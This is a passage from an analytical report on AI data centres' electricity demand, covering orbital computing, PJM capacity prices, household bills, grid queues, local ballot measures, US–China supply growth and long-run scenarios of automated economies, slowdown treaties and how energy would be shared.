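Inference suits satellites because a model can run on one or a few of them with little contact with the rest. The link to the ground shouldn't be a problem for text either. Turyshev calculates that a 1 MW satellite running at half capacity with a 10-gigabit link could exchange about 9 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing. If a short chat answer takes 0.34 Wh and involves 10 kilobytes, chat would need less than 1% of that. Still, Turyshev considers competing with data centres on the ground a less credible early use than computing for other satellites, such as processing images before sending them down.

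Training is much harder. Each rack works on its own share of the data, and then all the racks have to average their results before the next step. Van Berkel estimates that every byte exchanged between the two halves of the system supports about 500,000 operations. On the ground, 8,000 racks with dense cabling can perform about 2 × 10²¹ useful operations a second. If 8,000 satellites flew in a cube-shaped formation and exchanged data by laser at current speeds, only 10 terabytes a second could pass between the two halves:

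10¹³ bytes × 500,000 = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

That is 400 times slower than on the ground. In Google's design, 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of the formation's centre. The design aims for links 100 times as fast, but van Berkel still expects training in orbit to be uncompetitive for at least ten years.

Software may let satellites average their results less often, although Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to doing so at every step. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method (2023) lets groups of machines work separately for hundreds of steps and exchanges about 500 times less data than averaging at every step. The company tested it with small models and eight groups, so whether it would work for thousands of satellites is much less certain.

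### What low orbit does not solve

These cost comparisons leave out damage to others. The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's decision because the satellites would interfere with telescopes. The FCC replied that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. Old satellites burn up in the atmosphere and leave aluminium oxide particles. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of re-entering satellites a year changed temperatures in the upper atmosphere by 1.5°C. Replacing Starmind every five years would send 30 to 120 times that mass back into the atmosphere.

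Low orbit also does little to raise the limits on sunlight and heat. Even if satellites filled all the space up to 1,002 km above the Earth's surface, they and the Earth together would catch only a third more sunlight than the Earth does alone. A satellite 600 km up that radiated equally in all directions would send about 30% of its heat towards the Earth, although careful pointing could reduce this. Satellites in SpaceX's orbits could still avoid shortages of land, grid connections and permits. To use far more energy than reaches the Earth, a company would have to put its collectors in orbit around the Sun, as Dyson proposed, and use most of the energy there.

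## Who gets electricity now: prices, grid queues, votes and national rivalry

Data centres already compete for electricity with homes and factories, because a grid can deliver only so much power in a given place and year. Who gets it depends on what each user can pay, how long each waits for a connection, what voters allow and which country the grid is in. The best evidence comes from the United States, much of it from PJM, which runs the grid for 66 million people in 13 states and Washington, DC.

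### Rising prices in PJM

AI companies can often afford to pay several times what households pay for electricity, so they can outbid nearly everyone else when power is scarce. This may raise prices for other customers.

PJM's customers pay for electricity and for capacity, a promise by power plants to be available when demand peaks. PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, and uses a forecast of peak demand to decide how much to buy. The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026). The forecasts come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

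| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Data centres in the forecast (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | – |
| 2025/26 | $270 | 7.9 |
| 2026/27 | $329 | 12.0 |
| 2027/28 | $333 | 17.1 |
| 2028/29 | $325 | 21.5 |

A temporary cap held down prices in the last three auctions. Power Magazine reports a PJM simulation in which the latest auction would have cost $29.7 billion without the cap, instead of $16.4 billion. Monitoring Analytics attributes $6.3 billion of that $16.4 billion to data centres, and attributes $29.4 billion to them over the last four auctions.

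Customers pay these charges even if companies never build some of the data centres in the forecast. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that consumer advocates and the monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it removed data centres from the forecast.

In the first half of 2026, data centres added $11 to the wholesale cost of a megawatt-hour by raising capacity prices. If suppliers passed all of this on, a household using 900 kWh a month would pay about $10 more each month. The wholesale cost rose by $38 in total from a year earlier, so this effect accounts for less than a third of the increase. Most of the rest came from the price of electricity itself, which averaged $155 per megawatt-hour in January. Data centres probably raised that price too, but the monitor's $11 figure does not include this.

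In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) put more of the blame on PJM. They rebuilt its planning model and estimated that the model's errors cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells energy models, so it has an interest in finding such errors. Both explanations could be true, since a badly designed auction can make it more expensive to meet the same growth in demand.

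### Effects on household bills

It is less clear how much data centres have raised household bills. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) compares prices across states. *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the think tank NCEA, summarises a University of Southern California (USC) study of utilities. Rutgers Policy Lab (2026) examines bills after data centres opened. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of building all 38.9 GW of the data centres that companies have announced for Texas by 2030.

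| Study | Coverage | Effect on household prices |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–2024 | Down 0.4% for each 10% increase in data-centre capacity |
| USC study, as told by NCEA | Utilities, 2015–2025 | Up 0.6% when a utility's data-centre capacity doubles |
| Rutgers Policy Lab | Bills by utility | No statistically significant effect |
| Zhou and colleagues | Texas in 2030, modelled | Up 1.64 cents per kWh |

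Data centres can lower prices by helping to pay fixed costs, such as power lines, which make up much of a household's bill. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 TWh a year, so it has to charge 6 cents per kWh to cover them. If a data centre buys another 1 TWh a year and needs no new equipment, the charge falls to about 5.5 cents. If it needs new equipment costing more than $60 million a year, the charge rises above 6 cents.

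Watten and colleagues calculate that data centres lowered the average household's electricity price by 6% between 2019 and 2024. This figure is based on their estimate for the whole decade, whereas their estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone implies about 3%. To isolate the effect of data centres, they use the length of highway that a 1947 plan gave each state, because fibre-optic cables, which data centres need, tend to follow highways. The method fails if the highway plan is linked to electricity prices in some other way that their controls for population and economic output miss. For instance, states with a lot of highway for their population are also more rural. The study is therefore better evidence against a large price increase than for a decrease.

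In the USC study, regional wholesale prices rose by $3.44 per megawatt-hour in the year after a data centre arrived, but little of this reached households. Even when a utility's data-centre capacity doubled, the typical household paid less than $1 a month more. The increase appeared mainly at co-operatives and city-owned utilities, which probably have fewer ways to protect themselves from market prices. The study found no significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) cites a Georgia Tech paper that also found a small average increase in some counties.

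Zhou and colleagues project a much larger increase for Texas, about a tenth of what the average American household pays. About two-thirds of it comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from charges for new transmission.

Spare capacity probably explains much of the difference. The studies of past prices mostly cover years when grids had enough power plants, and PJM's capacity price did not jump until mid-2025. Costs can also take years to reach regulated bills. Rutgers Policy Lab found some signs of higher bills four to five years after a data centre opened. However, this evidence came from few places, and the pattern was not clear for whole utilities.

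Extrapolations such as RAND's assume that cost does not limit demand. That seems reasonable for electricity so far. PJM's latest capacity price adds about 1.4 cents per kWh for a site that runs constantly, or 2 cents an hour for an H100 chip that costs $1.12 an hour to own and run. But data centres used only about 4.5% of American electricity in 2024, so the price studies can't show how much other users would give up, or how governments would respond, if AI used half of the country's electricity.

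### Waiting for a connection

A company that can pay a high price may still wait years for a connection. High prices in PJM have so far brought little new supply. According to PJM's *2028/2029 BRA Results Report*, new and upgraded plants added only 525 MW to the latest auction. Utility Dive reports that the auction fell short by about 6,800 MW.

In August, PJM asked federal regulators to approve a separate "backstop" auction to buy the missing capacity (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*). PJM says that data centres' demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, and that the plan will succeed only if states protect their retail customers from the cost.

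Some companies avoid the wait by building gas plants at their data centres. Eco-Business reports that orders for gas turbines to power data centres rose by 70% in 2025, and that the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030. That would equal 9% to 16% of the capacity of the computing equipment in the IEA's Base Case. *The IEA Weighs in* reports that companies have proposed 70 GW of on-site power, but only 5.6 GW is under construction, nearly all of it in the United States.

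A company that builds its own power plant still has to wait for a turbine. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* adds that AI data centres' power use swings quickly, and that these swings are hard to match with on-site gas plants unless they have batteries.

On-site plants could still help other customers if they connect to the grid. When Zhou and colleagues modelled letting companies build gas plants next to data centres in Texas, household prices rose by 0.92 cents per kWh instead of 1.64, and the grid needed 5.4 GW of new transmission instead of 27.2 GW. But if those plants cost 50% more to build, the cheapest plan included 26.5 GW of new transmission.

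### Using less at peak hours

Data centres could also use less power in the few hours when a grid is short. PJM's board proposed such a plan in July (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). If all the data centres in PJM's latest forecast cut their use by about a third at the peak, they would make up the 6.8 GW shortfall. If they had to do this for 100 hours a year, they would lose about 0.4% of their annual computing, compared with the 8% a company loses by waiting one extra month for a connection. Batteries could reduce the loss further, and Eco-Business reports that data centres could have 20 to 25 GW of them by 2030.

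Data centres' ability to cut their electricity use helps less where the grid lacks power lines. If Texas added only power plants and batteries, prices in at least one location would exceed the market's $5,000 cap for about 400 to 1,200 hours between May and October, according to Zhou and colleagues. The upper figure is more than a quarter of that period. If Texas also built new lines, the total would fall to between 3 and 9 hours, and a data centre could easily cut its use for that long.

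Grid queues are evidence against forecasts for the years up to 2030 that assume grids can connect sites on time, such as Epoch AI's and RAND's extrapolations. They are weak evidence about the 2040s, because by then turbine factories may have caught up with demand and AI may have shortened the connection studies and paperwork.

### Local votes

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and 40 went against the data centres. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, sorts them by type:

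| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, for instance on large sites only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Other limits or conditions | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approval for data centres | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

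*Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists 21 of the measures in Ohio. Some Ohio towns banned only data centres that use more than 25 MW, a limit that would still exclude any large AI site. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans polled supported a temporary ban on new data centre construction.

*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that voters objected to utility costs and pollution. Trapnell also mentions water use, noise and land use. Public concern about prices has grown faster than the evidence from bills. In polls cited by NCEA, the share of people who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% a year later.

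Measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, so these towns are not a random sample. A local ban may also just move a project to the next county. Forecasters assume that companies can build where they plan to, and the votes could prevent that. So far they threaten particular sites more than national totals, though statewide bans would matter much more. Some opposition could outlast the power shortage, because people also object to the noise and land use of data centres.

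### Making data centres pay

In March 2026, seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect households from price increases caused by data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies can't keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction. He wants data centres to arrange their own power plants or buy capacity in a separate auction, under 15-year contracts.

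Watten and colleagues report that Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have sought financial commitments from large new customers, such as long-term contracts or minimum bills. With a minimum bill, a data centre pays a set amount even if it uses less power than planned, so other customers don't have to pay for equipment it leaves idle.

Such tariffs work best for equipment that serves one customer. They do not stop data centres from raising the wholesale price that everyone pays, which is the larger part of the increase in the Texas model. To limit that effect, companies would also have to add enough new supply to match their demand. Transmission charges still matter, because the increase for Texas households would be 1.87 cents instead of 1.64 if data centres did not share the cost of transmission.

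### Crowded grids and countries with few data centres

Companies distribute their data centres unevenly, which world totals don't show. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity used by six large American companies in 2030. They divide data centres' demand in each region by the region's generating capacity, and treat a result above 0.25 as a sign of high stress. Ireland comes close to 0.5 and Oregon exceeds 0.25, while Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.10.

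A low average does not guarantee that a particular site can get power. Zhou and colleagues added 5 GW of demand at six places in Texas without building anything new. At Houston, the grid failed to supply about 0.2% of the added demand over the season. At Childress, in the north of the state, it failed to supply about 85%. National forecasts that assume power can reach any site in the country would miss this difference.

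Most countries have little computing of their own. The IEA's *Energy for AI* reports that the United States, Europe and China account for about 85% of data centres' electricity use. These regions have roughly 30% of the world's people, so their data centres use about 13 times as much electricity per person as those elsewhere. The gap with poor countries is wider, because Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states raise the average for the rest of the world.

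People in countries without data centres can still use AI over the internet, so access to AI is less unequal than these figures suggest. But they depend on foreign companies, which may serve richer customers first when computing capacity is scarce. Models that calculate AI use from world population and average income, as En-ROADS does, leave this out.

### The United States and China

China is increasing its electricity supply much faster than the United States. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that consumption will grow by 5.5% in China in 2026 and by close to 2% in the United States. Generation has to grow by about as much, because grids can store little of the electricity they supply. China uses around 10,000 TWh a year, so 5.5% is about 550 TWh, more than all the world's data centres used in 2025. For the United States, 2% is about 80 TWh,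 as much generation as China adds in about two months.

Electricity is less likely to hold back AI in China than in the United States. In the IEA's Base Case, American data centres need roughly 40 TWh more each year until 2030, which is half of the current growth in US electricity supply but would be only 7% of the growth in China's. The United States also depends partly on China to expand its grid, because some power electronics and transformers need inputs from a few producers, notably Chinese ones, according to the IEA.

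China's plentiful electricity does not necessarily mean it will have more AI. Its electricity demand is growing mainly because of factories and electric cars, and extra power is of little use to a company that can't buy enough advanced chips, which American export controls restrict. Plentiful electricity can partly offset this disadvantage, because a chip that uses twice the power but is otherwise the same costs only slightly more to own and run.

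Slow growth in the United States' electricity supply is also weak evidence that the country could not build faster. American demand fell slightly between 2014 and 2020, as Watten and colleagues note, so power companies had little reason to expand. Even China's supply, growing at 5.5% a year, would take 13 years to double, whereas the first doubling takes about four years in Binder's model of the transition to full automation. Neither country's recent record shows whether robots could build power plants that quickly, or which country would allow it.

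## Competition and sharing in long-run scenarios

Engineering limits how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply. The actual rate would also depend on choices, such as how much output its owners reinvested, whether rival countries limited their own expansion, and how much energy people kept for themselves. A model can calculate the results of each choice, but predicting which choices people would make requires political judgement.

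### How much the economy reinvests

Binder's automated economy doubles about once a year if it reinvests everything, and every 20 months if people consume half of what it makes. The table below assumes that energy use starts at today's 20 TW and grows in proportion to output. The last two rows use doubling times from Binder's technical series, calculated with a standard economic model of how much people save.

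| Reinvestment | Doubling time | Growth in ten years | Energy use after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 year | 1,024-fold | 20,000 TW |
| Half | 20 months | 64-fold | 1,300 TW |
| Standard saving, factories running around the clock | 2.2 years | 23-fold | 470 TW |
| Standard saving, present working hours | 3 years | 10-fold | 200 TW |

Reinvesting half instead of everything therefore cuts energy use in year ten by a factor of 16, though that figure depends on rounding. If halving reinvestment exactly halves the growth rate, the faster economy doubles every ten months and uses 64 times as much energy as the slower one in year ten.

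Neither gap would fully appear on Earth. Waste heat from 660 TW would warm the planet by about 1°C, and the economy would pass 660 TW after about five years if it reinvested everything, or a little over eight if it reinvested half.

The table also starts with an economy already specialised in making machines. Binder's transition model instead starts from today's American economy. With construction delays of half a year, it doubles electricity supply in 4.1 years at full reinvestment and 4.3 years at half. Extra savings make little difference at first because too few factories make the machinery they would buy. The second doubling is complete after 6.0 years at full reinvestment and 6.6 at half. If later doublings took one year at full reinvestment and 20 months at half, supply ten years after full automation would be about 64 and 16 times today's level, respectively, a fourfold difference.

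Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output because those that didn't would fall behind. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would produce more than twice as much after two years.

But people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and private companies have little reason to build factories if no one will buy what they make. People who feared war or upheaval might also prefer to consume while they could. Rivalry itself could slow growth, because weapons don't make more machines, so a state that spent half its output on them would expand no faster than one that gave the same half to its citizens to consume.

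### What a two-year lead is worth

If two economies grow at the same rate and one starts earlier, the leader's advantage is:

ratio of outputs = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If two economies both double their output every year, the one with a two-year lead produces four times as much as the other. The ratio is 2.3 if output doubles every 20 months, and only 1.06 if it grows 3% a year. The ratio stays constant as long as both economies grow at the same rate.

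Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster. It uses a formula in which growth speeds up as output rises:

output after *t* years = *Y* ÷ (1 − *k* × *Y* × *t*)

Here *Y* is the starting output and *k* sets the speed. Suppose one country starts growing at 20% a year and another, half its size, at 10%. After four years the larger country produces six times as much as the smaller, and after 4.9 years about 51 times as much. The formula gives the larger country infinite output after five years, so some physical limit would have to end this growth before then.

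Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade grow more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow them all on its own, it would first need to produce more than half of the world's output. Forethought considers this possible, since Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

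No country makes everything it needs, and advanced chips depend on suppliers in many places. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level. An economy that still doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government might accept the loss.

The harder objection is that technology spreads. Followers can copy what the leader had to invent, and the leader's own companies would want to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Forethought's article *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* therefore expects that robots would mostly be built outside the United States, even if the US led in AI. It concludes that one country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A commenter on a repost of the article replies that leaks would become rare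 once AI did the research, because no people would know the secrets. That might protect designs, but a rival could still buy a robot and take it apart.

A company would find it harder still to catch up with the rest of the world. In Forethought's example, the company owns $1 trillion of factories and machines, and the rest of the world owns $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double nearly nine times to reach $400 trillion, which would take almost nine months if it doubled monthly or almost nine years if it doubled yearly.

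These scenarios concern who would own the energy supply more than how large it would be. Ownership could become permanent if the leader claimed the sunlight that misses the Earth, which is nearly all of it. According to Forethought (2026), SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and the first country to build industry in space would get the best orbits and the most practice. Even with a lead in launches, a country would be far from controlling the Sun's output, because collecting much of it would require factories in space that nobody has built.

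### Could a country afford to abstain?

Binder's argument that a local ban would only move the robots to a neighboring jurisdiction also applies to whole countries. If the United States abstained and China did not, China would soon have far more industry. If both abstained, they would have to stop everyone else, because Binder expects that someone would accept the robots.

If only some countries held back their energy use, they would do little to delay global growth. Suppose countries that use four-fifths of the world's energy kept their consumption flat while the rest doubled theirs every year. After ten years the world would use 206 times as much energy as now, compared with 1,024 times if every country had doubled its use annually. The restraint would have delayed reaching the 206-fold level by only 2.3 years.

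Until robots and chips are plentiful, the few countries that make advanced chips could refuse to sell them, so an agreement among those countries might hold back many others for years. The assumption that a country could build an automated economy almost anywhere is therefore weak for that period, though it may be true afterwards.

Some researchers think authoritarian states would expand fastest. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win "the race to industrial dominance". Such a state could override local objections to power plants and hold down consumption. If it reinvested everything while a democracy of the same size reinvested half, it would be four times as large as the democracy after five years.

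The claim that authoritarian states would expand faster than democracies is plausible, but it is a political judgement that no growth model supports. The record of existing governments offers limited guidance. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) notes that twenty years ago few observers expected China to rival the United States in technology. Slow Boring's *A warning sign for America about Trump’s personalist rule* notes that the richest countries are mostly democracies, and that most of the exceptions are small and live off natural resources. Both observations come from economies that depend on people's skills and initiative, so neither may hold once machines do the work. Democracies can build quickly when they decide to, as France did with its reactors in the 1980s.

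### Agreements to slow down

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. The United States and China would lead the agreement. According to an excerpt in *Plan A by AI 2040*, member countries would confine AI-run industry to special zones and limit growth in the production of robots and computing hardware to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots and computing equal to 5 billion H100 chips.

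These limits would still allow enormous energy use. At 1.5 kW each, 5 billion actual H100s would draw 7.5 TW, more than twice the world's average electricity consumption. If chips' energy efficiency kept improving by 40% a year from the H100's release in 2022, the same computing would take about 260 GW in 2032, more than half of the electricity the United States uses now. The robots would add about 80 GW if each drew 1 kW.

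*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a planned slowdown in which the economy would still roughly double every year. "We're not exactly de-growthers," the plan's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Semafor. The plan is meant to buy time for safety research, but for projecting energy use it belongs with fast-growth scenarios.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would restrict much more. MIRI's *Summary* says the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth the size of recent leading runs, and cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of 16 H100s draws about 24 kW, as much as 20 American homes. If countries obeyed the treaty and it prevented AGI, the automated economy and its energy demand would not develop.

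Large data centres need so much power that inspectors could find them easily. But the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, so a fixed limit on energy use would allow more capable systems each year unless governments kept lowering it. As a separate safeguard against cheating, Plan A would have countries place or build large data centres so that others could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed (Buteau, *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*).

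It is uncertain whether governments would sign an agreement. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the robot cap to be the hardest part to negotiate. The Center for American Progress reports that Anthropic wants AI companies to agree soon on a legal and checkable way to control their pace, and that OpenAI's chief scientist has also written in favour of a coordinated slowdown. Support from companies makes an agreement more likely, but companies can't commit their governments to one.

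### AI bidding against people for energy

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, models an economy in which people and AI agents both need resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy. For each group:

number in the next period = present number × *G*(resources per head)

The function *G* gives the group's growth for a given amount of resources. Thomas Malthus applied the same reasoning to human populations in 1798. If AI agents produce more from each unit of energy and multiply faster, they can pay more for energy, and they take a growing share of it.

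At present efficiencies, AI operators might be able to outbid households for energy by a wide margin. If an AI needed 10¹⁵ operations a second to do one person's work, it would draw about 240 W on a modern rack. World energy use for all purposes averages about 2.4 kW per person, enough to run ten such AIs. If an hour of one AI's work were worth $1 and the chips were already in place, their owner could pay up to about $4 per kWh, more than 20 times what an American household pays.

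Korinek and the economist Joseph Stiglitz find that when a machine that can do a person's job is added to the workforce, wages fall and the owners of capital gain the same amount, plus the machine's output. Capital then earns more, so firms build more of it, which can bring wages back to their old level. But if an essential resource cannot be produced, wages buy less and less, and the owners of that resource collect the gains.

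Robin Hanson reaches a similar result in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by software copies of human brains. Because anyone can make another copy cheaply, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running one, including its hardware, power and cooling. Biological humans can't live on such wages, but those who own a share of the economy can become rich.

In both scenarios, AI's own expansion drives energy demand, so total use rises until it reaches a physical or legal limit, even if people want to consume little. Energy supply is fixed only near such a limit. Below it, companies can build more panels to meet demand, as they would with any other product. During the expansion, people's energy use could therefore rise even while their share of the total fell. At 660 TW, people could use three times as much energy as today, and this would be only about 9% of the total.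 Competition would be strongest at the beginning, when power plant construction lags behind chip production, and again when the economy approached its limits.

### Jobs, ownership and guaranteed shares

The economist Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion) that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. If computing power is scarce, its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people. The argument requires a limit that applies to AI alone, such as a shortage of chips or a restriction on land and energy for data centres.

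The argument fails without such a limit. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* points out that if AI can do a person's work with fewer physical resources, it would be profitable to divert the resources that keep the person alive into more AI. *On comparative advantage and AGI* compares people with horses, which still have uses but are far fewer than before the car. It concludes that people may need an income that doesn't come from work.

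Korinek and Stiglitz see several ways to protect people who must compete with AI for scarce resources. Governments can tax land and other fixed resources heavily without reducing their supply, and pay the money to citizens. They could also forbid people to sell their share of scarce resources to AI, because people might sell too early and lose their protection. For energy, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving people permanent rights to a certain amount, or an income that rises with its price. If rights to one-tenth of 660 TW were divided equally among everyone alive, each person would have about 8 kW, over three times today's average.

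Under Plan A, governments would auction permits to deploy robots and computing hardware and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend, as Buteau explains. *Plan A by AI 2040* gives a permit price of about $200,000 per robot. At that price, permits for all 80 million American robots would raise $16 trillion, or about $47,000 for each American.

All these protections depend on governments continuing to enforce them. Wilbin quotes computer scientist David Duvenaud on the English aristocracy, which owned land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Landowners might do better this time because solar panels need land, but land would matter less if industry moved into space. Binder adds that governments have needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and that machines would end this dependence: "Full automation could make every state a petrostate."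 Norway and Alaska do share oil income with their residents, but they set up the necessary institutions while they still needed people's work and taxes, which is a reason to establish guaranteed shares before full automation.

### Narrow or wide access

The total energy demand of advanced AI depends on both how many people have AI workers and how many each person has. If all 8.2 billion people had 100 AI workers, with each worker running constantly at 240 W, the AI would draw about 200 TW, ten times the world's present energy use. If only a tenth of people had 100 each, it would draw 20 TW, but if that tenth had 1,000 each, the total would be 200 TW again.

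How widely material wealth is shared makes a clearer difference to energy use. Binder thinks an automated economy could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within about a decade. This would require output to grow more than tenfold, and if energy use grew in proportion, it would exceed 200 TW. If only the richest tenth of people lived that way and everyone else stayed as they are, the total would be no more than about 40 TW, because there is a limit to how many houses and cars a small group can use.

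Concentrated ownership leads to low energy use only if the owners mainly want to consume. Owners who wanted power over rivals, or to remake the world, could use as much energy as they could produce. Wide access would probably raise demand in the first years, when billions of people still lacked basic goods. Later, it might hold demand down if most people preferred comfort and a stable climate to further expansion and had the political power to insist on it.

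### Limits set by law

Governments could also limit energy use directly:

| Legal limit | Highest energy use | Compared with today | Time to reach it, doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat that warms the planet by 0.1°C | 66 TW | 3.3 times | 1.7 years |
| Solar panels on at most 1% of land | 60 TW | 3 times | 1.6 years |
| Waste heat that warms the planet by 1°C | 660 TW | 33 times | 5 years |

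The land limit assumes 40 W of electricity per square metre, as at a sunny site, and no other source of energy. Making the heat limit ten times stricter cuts the final level to a tenth but ends growth only 3.3 years sooner. Governments would therefore have little time to negotiate limits once the expansion began.

A ban on fossil fuels, by contrast, slows growth without setting a maximum. If it lengthened the doubling time of Binder's economy from one year to two, energy use would grow 32-fold in ten years instead of 1,024-fold.

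Heat limits would face the same political problem as limits on CO₂, since each country gains from its own energy use while the whole world shares the warming. Countries would also have to agree on how to divide the total. Dividing 660 TW equally among all people would give the United States about 27 TW, nine times what it uses now. Dividing it in proportion to present energy use would give the United States roughly 100 TW, and poorer countries would have good reason to reject that.

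The table below compares the main assumptions. Unless marked otherwise, the effects are for an economy that has finished its transition and doubles every year.

| Assumption | Who makes or discusses it | Effect on energy use | What remains a political judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People consume half of output | Binder | 16 times lower after ten years; about 4 times if the transition is included | How much owners would reinvest |
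| Countries with four-fifths of energy use abstain | Binder, who doubts it would last | 5 times lower after ten years | Whether the others would join them |
| One country outgrows the rest | Forethought | Little change in the total; most of it in one country | Whether the leader would block the spread of technology |
| A treaty caps robots and computing | AI Futures Project | Economy still roughly doubles each year | Whether rivals would sign and comply |
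| AI competes for fixed resources | Korinek; Hanson | Total rises to the limit; people's share falls | Whether laws would protect that share |
| Everyone becomes rich, instead of a tenth of people | Binder gives the output needed | Over 200 TW instead of at most 40 TW | Who would own the machines |
| Law limits warming from waste heat to 0.1°C | Illustration | At most 66 TW | Whether countries would accept and divide it |

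These effects don't simply multiply. If every country enforced the same heat limit, for example, an economy that reinvested half its output and one that reinvested all of it would end up using the same amount of energy, a few years apart.
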